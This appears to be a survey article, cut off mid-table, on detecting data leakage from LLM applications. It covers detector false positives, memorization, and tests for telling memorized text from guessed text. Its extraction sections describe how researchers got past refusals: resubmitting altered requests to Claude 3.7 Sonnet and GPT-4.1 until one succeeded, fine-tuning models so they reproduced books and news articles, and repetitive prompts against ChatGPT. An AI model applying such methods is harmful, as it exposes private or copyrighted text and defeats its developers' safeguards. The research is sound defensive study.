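# Detecting data leakage from deployed AI systems, and false positives in AI security testing

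## What a leak is, and what a false positive is

Data leakage from a deployed AI system occurs when the system exposes information to someone who is not entitled to it. The systems covered here are applications built on large language models: customer-service chatbots, search assistants over company documents, coding tools, and agents that carry out tasks with a user's permissions. They can expose text the model learned from in training, as well as data that users and companies supply while the application runs. Security testers look for both kinds of leak, mostly with programs that send many prompts or read many answers. These programs also produce false positives, which are reports of leaks that did not happen. Because real leaks are rare among ordinary answers, false positives can easily outnumber them.

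The definition covers more than the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists prompts, retrieval components, memory stores, tool interfaces, monitoring and human operators as parts of the deployed system. The companies that host the model also count, since they handle the same text.

### One request, part by part

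Suppose an employee asks the company's HR chatbot how many days of paid leave they have left this year, and whether time off for an operation in March will count against those days. The question contains a health detail, and the answer will require a payroll record.

The web page contains both the employee's question and the answer, so any browser extension with permission to read the page can read them. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position* that privacy research on language models has focused on the wrong areas, and they point to popular extensions that collect extensive user data despite their privacy claims.

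The page sends the question to the application, a program that the company wrote or rents. The application identifies the user, stores earlier conversations, and assembles the context, which is everything the model receives for this one answer. The application's developers and administrators can usually read all of this.

The context includes the developer's instructions for how the chatbot should behave, often called the system prompt. Users do not normally see it, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the question, and a user may get the model to repeat it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to treat the prompt as configuration that outsiders may recover and to keep secrets out of it.

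The application then searches a document store for passages about sick leave. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program has already cut the company's documents into chunks and turned each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that the application can find passages close in meaning to the question. The store may hold both the staff handbook, which everyone may read, and personnel files, which are restricted to very few people. According to *Data Leakage*, an article by the security vendor CrowdStrike, a common fault is that the indexing step strips out the access lists attached to the original documents, or the search ignores them. The model then receives a passage with no indication of who may see it.

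The application calls a tool to query the payroll database for the number of remaining days. The query includes the employee's identity and perhaps the reason for the absence, and whoever runs the payroll service can read it. The tool may also log in with an account that can open every employee's record, in which case only the application's own checks limit the query to one employee's record.

Many applications next send the whole context (the question, instructions, retrieved passages and payroll result) to a router, a service that forwards requests to whichever hosting company is cheapest or free at the moment. Some routers keep this data. Mireshghallah and Li note that the router OpenRouter has offered free models on condition that it logs all prompts and completions. The employee has no practical way of knowing that a router is involved.

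The inference provider runs the model on its own servers and usually needs the context in readable form to compute an answer. It may store the text afterwards to look for abuse, or promise zero data retention (ZDR), which means deleting the text once it has processed the request. Some of providers' worst accidents have involved stored data. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek was open to the public internet. It contained over a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys.

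The model's weights, the numbers set during training, carry traces of the training texts. The model can sometimes reproduce one of these texts, which researchers call memorization. Answering the leave question does not change the weights, so the model retains nothing about the operation in March after answering, although every other part on the route may.

Logs collect copies of data from all of these parts. Developers keep logs to find faults, and CrowdStrike warns that debug and audit logs often contain the sensitive text in plain form. Engineers, support staff and outside monitoring companies may have access to them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the insider or operator as a separate type of attacker, who needs no clever prompt because they already have access to the logs and data stores.

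### Training data, run-time data, and another meaning of the term

The text inside the weights is training data. Everything else on the route is run-time data: the question, the conversation history, the instructions, the retrieved passages and the tool results. Android Developers' *Prevent sensitive information disclosure*, Google's guidance for app makers, also distinguishes between what a model repeats from its training and what it reveals from a user's session. Mireshghallah and Li divide the data into three types: user interactions, retrieved material and publicly available data. The first two enter at run time, while public data mostly enters through training.

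Run-time data can later become training data, so a question stored in a log this year may leave traces in a model's weights next year. Under terms introduced in September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer conversations unless the user opted out, and raised the retention period for users who did not opt out from 30 days to five years. At the major providers, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down could release a whole conversation for training even if the user had opted out.

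The division matters to a tester because each kind of data needs its own test and fix. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that a privacy evaluation has to name where the data is, since a defense against memorization doesn't secure a document search with loose permissions, and permissions on the search don't protect a password that someone pasted into the instructions. Research has covered these places unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data. Context leakage through agents and two other kinds of incident, both involving personal facts that a model infers or gathers from the web, together made up less than 8%.

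Machine-learning researchers also use "data leakage" for an unrelated mistake that doesn't expose any secrets, and searches for the term return both meanings. In their sense, a model looks better than it is because it had information during training or testing that it should not have had. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the thing it predicts, produced by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. For example, a model might predict high blood pressure from data that includes whether the patient takes drugs for it. Kapoor and Narayanan found the error in 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers.

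### How OWASP classes disclosure

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks the risks for language-model applications. The current edition, OWASP (2026), came out in August and places sensitive information disclosure second, behind prompt injection (input that makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend). Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the entry as covering confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data that leaves through an unauthorized channel. The older entry, OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, focused on what a model reveals in its output. The new one covers more channels, which Respan (2026), a vendor of testing software, summarizes as including the visible answer, tool-call arguments, the model's written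 reasoning, logs, embeddings and even response times.

Two neighboring entries overlap with this one. Hidden Context Exposure, in eighth place, covers the extraction of instructions and other material that the application gives the model without showing the user. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, in ninth, includes searches that return another customer's documents. One leaked personnel file could reasonably fit two of these categories, so counting findings by OWASP category is a poor way to count leaks.

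OWASP based its 2026 ranking three quarters on a vote of practitioners and one quarter on 6,639 classified incidents. The vote and the incidents agreed closely on disclosure, which is decent evidence that the problem is common relative to other risks. But the incidents come from public databases, and nobody recorded how many harmless answers the same systems gave. The ranking therefore can't be used to estimate how often an answer contains a leak, and the value of an alarm depends heavily on that rate.

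### What an alarm is worth

A hypothetical detector reads 10,000 chatbot answers, 10 of which contain a real leak. It catches 95% of real leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. The table defines the usual terms and gives the expected value of each.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive (TP) | A real leak that the detector flags | 9.5 |
| False negative (FN) | A real leak that it misses | 0.5 |
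| False positive (FP) | A harmless answer that it flags | 99.9 |
| True negative (TN) | A harmless answer that it passes | 9,890.1 |
| Recall | Share of real leaks that it flags: TP / (TP + FN) | 95% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless answers that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) | 1% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are real: TP / (TP + FP) | about 9% |

The detector raises about 109 alarms, and 9 or 10 of them are real. Someone who hears "95% recall, 1% false positives" and expects most alarms to be right has made an error known as the base-rate fallacy: the mistake is to ignore how rare the thing was to begin with. With p for the share of answers that contain a leak, r for recall and f for the false positive rate,

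precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

When p is small, most of the denominator comes from harmless answers, so precision depends far more on f than on r. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. On a test set in which half the answers contain leaks, the same detector would have a precision of 99%, so a product can do very well on a benchmark and still overwhelm its users with false alarms.

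Security engineers have known this since at least 1999, when Axelsson worked it through for programs that watch computers for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only around 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond. He acknowledged that his numbers were assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare event.

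Precision is also low in recent measurements on language-model systems. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of AI agents under an attacker's control, which are a different target from leaks but equally rare. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scores a random attack above a random harmless run about 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of runs and an alarm threshold aimed at 80% recall, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. At 0.1%, the rate in the worked example, precision dropped to 0.004. Precision also depended on the type of harmless run. At the 2% rate, it was 0.117 against plainly benign runs and 0.039 against runs chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. A vendor's precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless cases used to measure it.

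Benchmarks are still useful for choosing between tools. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of language models that check papers for bad citations, found that when 2% of citations are bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. But recall and false positive rate don't depend on how common bad citations are, so if one tool has a higher ratio of recall to false positive rate than another, a smaller share of its flags will be false alarms at any base rate. This assumes that the harmless cases in practice resemble those in the benchmark, which the results on hijacked agents give some reason to doubt.

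Testers should also state whether they count false positives per answer or per conversation. If errors are independent, a 1% false positive rate per answer means that about 18% of 20-answer conversations will contain at least one false positive.

### Three ways a finding can be wrong

Using the table requires knowing which answers contain a real leak. In practice, a detector flags an answer as containing, for example, a home address, and an assessor has to establish whether the address is real, whether it came from the reported source, and whether the reader had a right to it. A finding can fail on any of these points.

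*Invented data* is the failure in which the information is not real. A language model can produce a salary or access key that has the right format but belongs to no one. If a tester asks the personnel chatbot for a colleague's pay and receives a figure, only a comparison with the payroll record will show whether the chatbot leaked real data. A made-up figure does not disclose the colleague's pay, but it can still do harm, and OWASP has a separate entry, Misinformation, for output that is wrong but credible.

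A *wrong source* finding concerns real data that did not come from the place the report names. A tester may see an employee's correct address and conclude that the model memorized it, when the application had just fetched it from a personnel file. Conversely, a working password in an answer may have come from training data rather than the company's own documents. Mireshghallah and Li cite a count of about 12,000 live keys and passwords in one public web archive that developers use for training. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) separates memorization from inference, in which a model derives a sensitive attribute from the context without having memorized it, so there may be no stored copy to find. For example, an employee's mention of a tram line and a school could help a model infer their address. An assessor should not simply delete a wrong-source finding, because the data may have leaked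 from somewhere else, and the repair depends on where.

With an *entitled recipient*, the data is real and the source is right, but the person who received it was allowed to have it. An employee reading their own leave balance is a simple example. A tester who signs in as an administrator will produce many more of these false positives, since that account may open files that an ordinary user's cannot. Detectors have difficulty catching this error because access rights are set out in permission lists and contracts, outside the text of the answer. The same stored prompt on an inference provider's server can be ordinary record-keeping under one customer's contract and a breach under another's that promises zero data retention.

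## How models memorize training data and give it back

A tester who finds a colleague's real home address in a chatbot's answer still has to establish where it came from. The model may have memorized it from its training data. Testers can't search a model's weights for text as they would search a file, so they study memorization by measuring the probabilities the model assigns to a text and by prompting the model to see what it produces.

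### The probability of a whole continuation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A decoding rule then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output. Most chatbots instead sample, picking each token at random according to its probability. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) points out that the resulting variation in output comes from the decoding rule alone, since the probabilities in a trained model stay fixed.

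The probability of a whole continuation is the product of its token probabilities, each computed from everything that precedes the token:

P(continuation | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

If a continuation has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is their product, 0.36, so it will appear in about 36 of 100 samples. This probability falls quickly with length. A continuation of fifty tokens (about 37 words) has a probability of only 0.5% if each token has a probability of 0.9, and about 61% if each has a probability of 0.99.

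Training adjusts the weights so that the training texts become more probable. For most texts, this makes common phrases and facts more probable without making any single document stand out. But the model gives a memorized sequence unusually high probability because it saw that sequence in training. A sequence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so even a modest rise at each token makes the whole sequence much more probable. Lemley and Cooper describe an extreme case in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a model that anyone can download. After the opening words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the book's own next token was by far the most probable at each step, and a short snippet was enough to generate a near-exact copy of all 304 pages.

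A memorized text can also be too improbable ever to appear. Suppose that the tokens of a 50-token passage would have an average probability of 0.15 each if the model had never seen the passage, but training on it raises the average to 0.4. The probability of the whole passage rises from about 10⁻⁴¹ to about 10⁻²⁰, which is still too low for anyone ever to see it in an answer. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used similar text from outside the training data to set the probability thresholds above which they considered 50-token book passages memorized by Llama 3.1 70B. The thresholds fell between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. They therefore propose to call memorization "extractable" only if the text is also nearly certain to come out within a realistic number of attempts.

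The number of attempts follows from the probability. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the number n needed for a chance c of at least one success is

n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − q),

a relation that Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, take from earlier work on sampling. For a 95% chance, a text with q = 0.1 needs 29 attempts and one with q = 0.001 needs 2,995. The passage at 10⁻²⁰ would need about 3 × 10²⁰, or some nine and a half million years at a million attempts a second.

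### Testing with a prefix

The standard test starts with a text known to be in the training data. The tester takes 100 tokens, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix), and counts a success if greedy decoding produces exactly the other 50 (the suffix). *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common procedure in both research and developers' release reports. The length guards against coincidence, since many models could complete a five-word stock phrase without having memorized anything. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens as the field's minimum for claiming extraction.

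The standard test misses a good deal of memorized text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B a prefix from *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding produced slightly different wording from the novel's, so the test recorded a failure. But the exact suffix had a probability of 0.1431 under ordinary sampling, so the model would reproduce it about once in every seven attempts.

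The probabilistic version of the test computes the probability of the true suffix directly and counts a success if it is above some minimum, which Cooper, Lemley and colleagues set at 0.001. This takes a single pass of the model over the text and no sampling. However, the tester needs the token probabilities, which companies usually don't reveal for commercial models.

Near-verbatim tests also accept suffixes with a few tokens changed. In the *Gatsby* example, three versions, including the exact text, had a combined probability of 0.3579, more than twice that of the exact text alone. These near matches matter because a medical history leaked with one comma missing still exposes the patient. However, there are too many variants to check individually. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has over 10¹² versions that differ in at most two places. Sampling is also slow, since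 estimating a probability near 0.001 can take around 100,000 attempts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues instead use a search that keeps only the most probable partial continuations at each step. It gives a guaranteed minimum for the combined probability and takes about as much computation as 20 samples. For one open model, OLMo 2 32B, the search raised the share of tested Wikipedia passages that counted as extractable from 1.42% to 2.57%.

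In all three versions, reproducing a long enough passage is good evidence that the model memorized it. A model that fails to reproduce the passage may still have memorized it, since a different prompt or decoding rule might produce the text.

### What raises memorization

Research before 2025 had established the main factors that affect how much training data a model gives back. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) summarizes them as the number of copies of a text in the training data, the size of the model and the amount of context in the prompt.

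Repetition increases memorization because each copy pushes the weights toward the same sequence. Developers remove duplicates before training, but this helps less with texts that circulate in many slightly different versions, such as a famous speech or a much-quoted novel. Larger models have more capacity to encode individual sequences as well as general patterns, and they memorize more of the same data.

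A longer prompt can make memorized text easier to extract, though it does not change what the weights contain. A short prompt such as "Please contact" fits millions of documents, so the model spreads its probability over all their continuations. Fifty tokens from one letter may fit only that letter. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz et al., 2026) found that extraction success rose sharply as prompts grew from 25 to 50 tokens, with little gain after that. The pattern varied by dataset, and on one set of hospital records, a longer prompt sometimes lowered the success rate for a model that had not been trained on those records.

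These factors are not enough to predict whether a model will reproduce a particular text. Lemley and Cooper tried the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a plausible story with the right character names but did not reproduce the book. Estimates of the share of training data that models memorize range from 0.1% to 10%, and Lemley and Cooper warn that each figure depends on the model, the data and the extraction method.

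The way a model generates text may also affect how much training data it leaks. Luo and colleagues tested diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps and in varying order, whereas ordinary models write from left to right. On matched tests with personal data, the diffusion models leaked substantially less than the ordinary ones.

### Models fine-tuned on private records

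Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, often a company's own. It poses a particular privacy risk because the data may be patient files or support tickets that never appeared on the web, and because one person may appear in many records. *TRAP* (2026), a study of when fine-tuned models memorize sensitive details, cites earlier findings that such models leak personal information at higher rates.

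Noor and colleagues measured how many times a value must be repeated in training data before a model reproduces it. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, with each value appearing between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that preceded a value and checked whether the value appeared in the output. Llama 3.2 1B returned 16.4% of the values repeated five times, 64.4% of those repeated ten times and 94.7% of those repeated 20 times. Gemma 2 2B reached 88.1% at ten repetitions, while Gemma 3 1B stayed near zero at ten and reached 61.7% at 50. In a further experiment, they varied the repetitions of the same 50 values, and extraction from Gemma 2 rose from none at one repetition to 90% at ten. Because the values stayed the same, the increase is hard to attribute to some values being easier to extract than others.

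Szep and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in real German hospital discharge summaries. The number of times a patient's or doctor's name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Differences between the two studies probably account for much of this contrast. Noor and colleagues repeated identical examples and trained the models to produce the private value as their answer. In the hospital data, names recurred in different contexts and were irrelevant to the task, which was to write a follow-up plan. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when Szep and colleagues used about ten times the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. Counting how often a customer appears in the records is therefore useful as a warning, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a model will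 reveal that customer's name.

The hospital study also shows how much a leak count depends on the counting rule. Given the 50 tokens before a name, the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B produced the correct name once. Under a looser rule, which accepts any name that occurs anywhere in the dataset, the count was 1,604. But the model scored 1,940 under the looser rule before fine-tuning, when it had never seen these private records. Most of those hits must be names common enough for a model to produce anyway, so a report that gave only the 1,604 figure would describe a serious leak on almost no evidence. When the prompt also included the first letter of the name, the model produced the correct name 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after, although the number of distinct names was 15 both times. Szep and colleagues treat the results from these prompts as a rough lower bound, since more elaborate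 attacks can recover more.

Noor and colleagues also tested a defense, differentially private training, which limits how far any single example can move the weights and adds random noise to each update. None of 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded against models trained this way, even for values repeated 50 times. But the training considerably reduced some models' accuracy. Llama's fell from 79% to 47% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Limiting each example's influence without adding noise kept accuracy up but did not reliably stop the leaks. Using differential privacy only in the original training did not protect fine-tuning data either. VaultGemma, which Google trained from scratch with differential privacy, still returned 45.8% of the values that appeared 50 times in ordinary fine-tuning.

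Statistical scores take less computation than extraction, but they did not reliably identify the records at risk in Noor and colleagues' experiments. A leading score for telling training examples from unseen ones predicted which values the model would reveal with an AUROC of only 0.544, where 0.5 is chance. The simplest score, based on how well the model predicted each value, reached 0.691.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and after

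In the first widely known extraction study, published in 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using only prompts and outputs. They recovered hundreds of verbatim training sequences, including rare and sensitive content, according to Luo and colleagues. *TRAP* notes that the recovered material included contact details.

Extracting training data from chatbots seemed harder because developers train them further to hold a conversation and follow policies. This process is called alignment, and an aligned chatbot tends to reply to a prefix instead of continuing it. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues still extracted training text from ChatGPT, using simple, repetitive prompts unrelated to that text. They could not inspect OpenAI's training data, so they counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably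 used. Ahmed and colleagues report that the longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

Since then, companies have added refusals and filters that block copyrighted text, but researchers have found other ways to extract it, including through the fine-tuning services that companies sell to developers. Cooper describes experiments in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and recovered parts of *New York Times* articles from the original training data. This leak differs from the hospital example because the text was already in the weights, and fine-tuning removed the behavior that kept the model from outputting it.

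In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced at most 26 consecutive words verbatim. Afterwards, single verbatim passages exceeded 460 words, even when the fine-tuning data came from a different author. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had almost no such effect, which suggests that training on real books, not the summary task, led the models to reproduce memorized text again.

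The study's headline figure, that models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, is much weaker. Cooper, also a lead author on the January 2026 book study, objects that it counts any match of five or more words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt. For a typical book, that could mean 30,000 outputs, about a hundred times the length of the book. Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports the objection. In the experiments across different authors, 76.6% of the words counted as covered were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. Cooper accepts the long matches as genuine extraction, and they are extensive for a few titles. For GPT-4o, matches of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of *Coraline*.

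### Thirteen books and four production models

Ahmed and colleagues asked whether commercial systems would reproduce whole books without fine-tuning. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They used thirteen books, eleven of them under US copyright, and chose mostly titles that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily.

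The researchers first gave the system a sentence or so from the beginning of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply came close to the true text, they then asked repeatedly for more, without supplying any more of the book. Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers submitted many altered versions of the request until one succeeded.

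To measure the overlap, a program found runs of words that the output and the book shared in the same order. It joined runs separated by no more than two words and discarded results shorter than 20 words. It then joined the remaining runs if they were separated by no more than ten words and discarded results shorter than 100 words. The score, which Ahmed and colleagues call near-verbatim recall, is the number of matched words that remained divided by the length of the book. The rule is deliberately strict so that a chance match is very unlikely to count, but it misses passages that come out in the wrong order or in small fragments.

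The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

| System | Share of book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Altered requests before success | Cost of continuation phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | none needed | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | none needed | $8.16 |
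| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 5,179 | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most combinations of book and system yielded 10% or less. Extraction failed in the first phase on all four systems for the novel *The Duchess War* and for a novel published in July 2025, after the systems' training data ended. The researchers had included the second novel as a check on the method.

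A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok is about 3,700 words. A low percentage also doesn't mean that a model has memorized little. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so its 4.0% mostly reflects where it stopped. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text when they restarted the procedure at each chapter and retried after refusals.

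The researchers warn against reading the table as a ranking because they tuned the settings separately for each system, used altered requests on only two of them, and mostly reported the best run. Changing the settings alone considerably changed the amount recovered from Gemini. The figures also apply only to the versions tested. By late November 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application, although the procedure still worked on some of the tested systems when the researchers checked in December. The study does establish that people could extract very long passages of memorized books in 2025 despite commercial safeguards. Whole books came only from Claude, and only after altered requests, while Gemini and Grok returned most of *Harry Potter* without them.

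### Personal data and famous books

The *Harry Potter* result does not show that a chatbot could recite an ordinary person's file. The web has many copies and quotations of a famous novel, but a private address may appear in the training data once or not at all. In Noor and colleagues' repeated-value experiment, Gemma 2 returned none of the values that appeared only once in its training data. However, their models were small, and larger models memorize more.

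The attacker also needs different information to start with. Anyone can supply the first sentence of a novel, but to prompt for a phone number with the standard test, an attacker needs the words that came just before it in the training data. Both fine-tuning studies assume that the attacker has those words. That assumption is realistic for a former employee with an old copy of the records, or for someone with an anonymized version of a medical file, but much less realistic for a stranger who knows only a name.

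At the same probability per token, a model is more likely to reproduce a short string exactly than a long one. If an email address takes up eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, the whole address will appear in about 6% of samples. A 50-token passage with the same token probabilities would appear about twice in a hundred million. A short private detail can therefore leak from a model that would almost never reproduce the full document around it. The 50-token minimum doesn't help in judging such a leak. A correct random-looking phone number is strong evidence despite being short, while a correct common surname is hardly evidence at all.

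An attacker also has to recognize which outputs are correct. Ahmed and colleagues could compare every output with the published book. Someone who samples a hundred different phone numbers for the same person may have the right one but no way to tell which it is, unless the model returns it far more often than the others. A tester who already holds the record can identify the match, so a test that counts any match in many samples may overstate what a stranger could learn. An attacker's uncertainty only partly protects the person concerned, since the attacker can check some details, such as an email address, by trying them.

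## Telling memorized text from text the model could have guessed

A match between a model's output and a record the tester holds does not prove that the model memorized the record. The model may have guessed the text because it was the most likely continuation, or copied it from the prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues argue that many memorization studies can't rule out these explanations because they lack controls. They propose running the same procedure on comparable text that the model cannot have memorized, and claiming memorization only for results that exceed this baseline.

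### Matches that prove nothing

In one deliberately absurd experiment, a chat version of OLMo 2 32B was given the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and told to repeat them word for word. It succeeded for 70.1% of them, which could be mistaken for a huge leak. For 3,000 entries from after the end of the training data, the rate was 70.6%. The model was copying from the prompt in both cases, so we can't infer anything about its training from the matches.

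Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had noticed this loophole in their 2021 study of GPT-2, and they closed it by allowing only short prompts. They still got false positives from text such as the numbers from 1 to 100, or one phrase repeated many times. A capable model will continue such text whether or not it appeared in training.

The second warning is that a published test can count a text as memorized even if it wasn't in the training data. In 2024, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorized if a computer search can find a prompt, shorter than the text itself, that makes the model produce it. The resulting prompts look like gibberish. They found one for a line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." Cooper and colleagues got the same 17-token line from Llama 2 13B with a 14-token prompt. They then tried a 23-token remark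 that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended. A 22-token prompt produced it.

Llama may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but passing this test doesn't prove that it did. The Brunson prompt contained several words from the remark, so the search had put part of the answer in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues also had to loosen the success rule, because the published code often accepted prompts that failed to reproduce the text. Their result is a single counterexample, so it can't be used to estimate how often the method goes wrong.

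### A threshold taken from controls

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a five-step conformal test, a statistical method that ranks a new case among known ones.

1. Choose the candidates, which are the texts that the model may have memorized, and N matched controls. The controls have the same source, format and length as the candidates, but neither they nor close copies of them were in the training data.
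2. Fix the model, the prompts, the decoding rule and the score. The score is usually the probability of a text's ending given its beginning.
3. Choose a target false positive rate, α, before looking at any scores.
4. Score the controls and sort them from highest to lowest. The threshold is the Kth-highest control score, where K is α × (N + 1), rounded down.
5. Score each candidate in exactly the same way, and claim memorization only if its score is above the threshold. A tie does not count.

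The same rule can be written as a p-value, which measures how unusual the candidate's score would be for a text that the model had never seen:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1).

The tester claims memorization if p is at most α.

Suppose a company suspects that a model memorized one of its customer letters. It has 99 similar letters that were never in the training data, and it accepts a 5% false positive rate. K is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. If the five highest control scores are 0.020, 0.011, 0.008, 0.006 and 0.004, a letter that scores 0.005 has four controls above it, so its p-value is (1 + 4) / 100 = 0.05 and the company can claim memorization. A letter that scores exactly 0.004 ties with the fifth control, which raises its p-value to 0.06, too high to support the claim.

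If the model never saw the suspect letter, and the company picked it in the same way as the controls, then its score comes from the same distribution as theirs. The letter is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Only the top five places lead to a claim, so the chance of a false claim is 5%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 99 controls, the lowest usable false positive rate is 1%, which requires the candidate to beat every control. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls. The 5% rate is also an average over all the sets of controls the company might have drawn. If the draws are independent, the true rate for a particular set of 99 is usually between about 1.7% and 10%. Larger sets narrow this range.

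The test needs no special rule for the "repeat after me" prompt. The controls score as high as the candidates, which raises the threshold, so the tester can't claim that the model memorized anything. The same happens with any trick that works equally well on text from inside and outside the training data.

### Ten tokens against fifty

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. Their candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends. The 5,000 controls came from entries dated 2024. The researchers first ran the standard test, with 50-token prompts and greedy decoding.

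With endings of 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages. The same procedure flagged 1.84% of the control passages, which the model never saw, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions (1.84/7.54) are false positives. All the candidates were in the training data, so "false positive" here means a match that the model would have produced by good prediction even if it had never seen the passage. The comparison can't identify which matches those are.

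The model reproduced 50-token endings for 0.74% of training passages and 0.04% of controls. Only one control matched, and it turned out to contain text from before the cutoff, so 0.04% is too high an estimate of how often the model could guess an ending. When the ending was a single token, the model predicted it correctly for 65% of training passages and 58% of controls.

Greedy decoding gives only a yes or no for each passage. Cooper and colleagues also scored the passages by probability and set the false positive rate at 0.1%. An ending counted only if its probability reached a threshold, which was 0.95 for 10-token endings and 0.0000089 for 50-token endings. After subtracting the false positive rate, they could attribute more of the long endings (2.64%) than the short ones (1.06%) to memorization, even though the model reproduced the long ones far less often.

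Cooper, Lemley and colleagues checked their fixed minimum of 0.001 on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after the cutoff, and the extraction rate stayed near zero, which supports their positive results. But the calibrated threshold for long endings is about a hundred times lower, so the fixed minimum misses some passages that the model did memorize.

Calibration also helps in comparing models of different sizes, because larger models are better at both guessing and memorizing. Using ordinary sampling and a false positive rate of about 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues attributed 2.74% of the 50-token endings to memorization in the 7B version of OLMo 2, 3.68% in the 13B version and 3.70% in the 32B version. The two larger models are indistinguishable at that level, but the 32B model has a higher rate than the 13B model when the test is less strict.

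### A census of four books

A copyright dispute is usually about one particular book, so the Wikipedia design, which samples from a population, doesn't fit. Cooper and colleagues instead scored every overlapping 50-token passage of a book, using the 50 tokens before each passage as the prompt. They did the same for a book by the same author published after Llama 3.1 70B's training cutoff. They used the highest score in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten, as the threshold for the earlier one.

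| Book in the training data | Control book | Threshold | Share of book above threshold |
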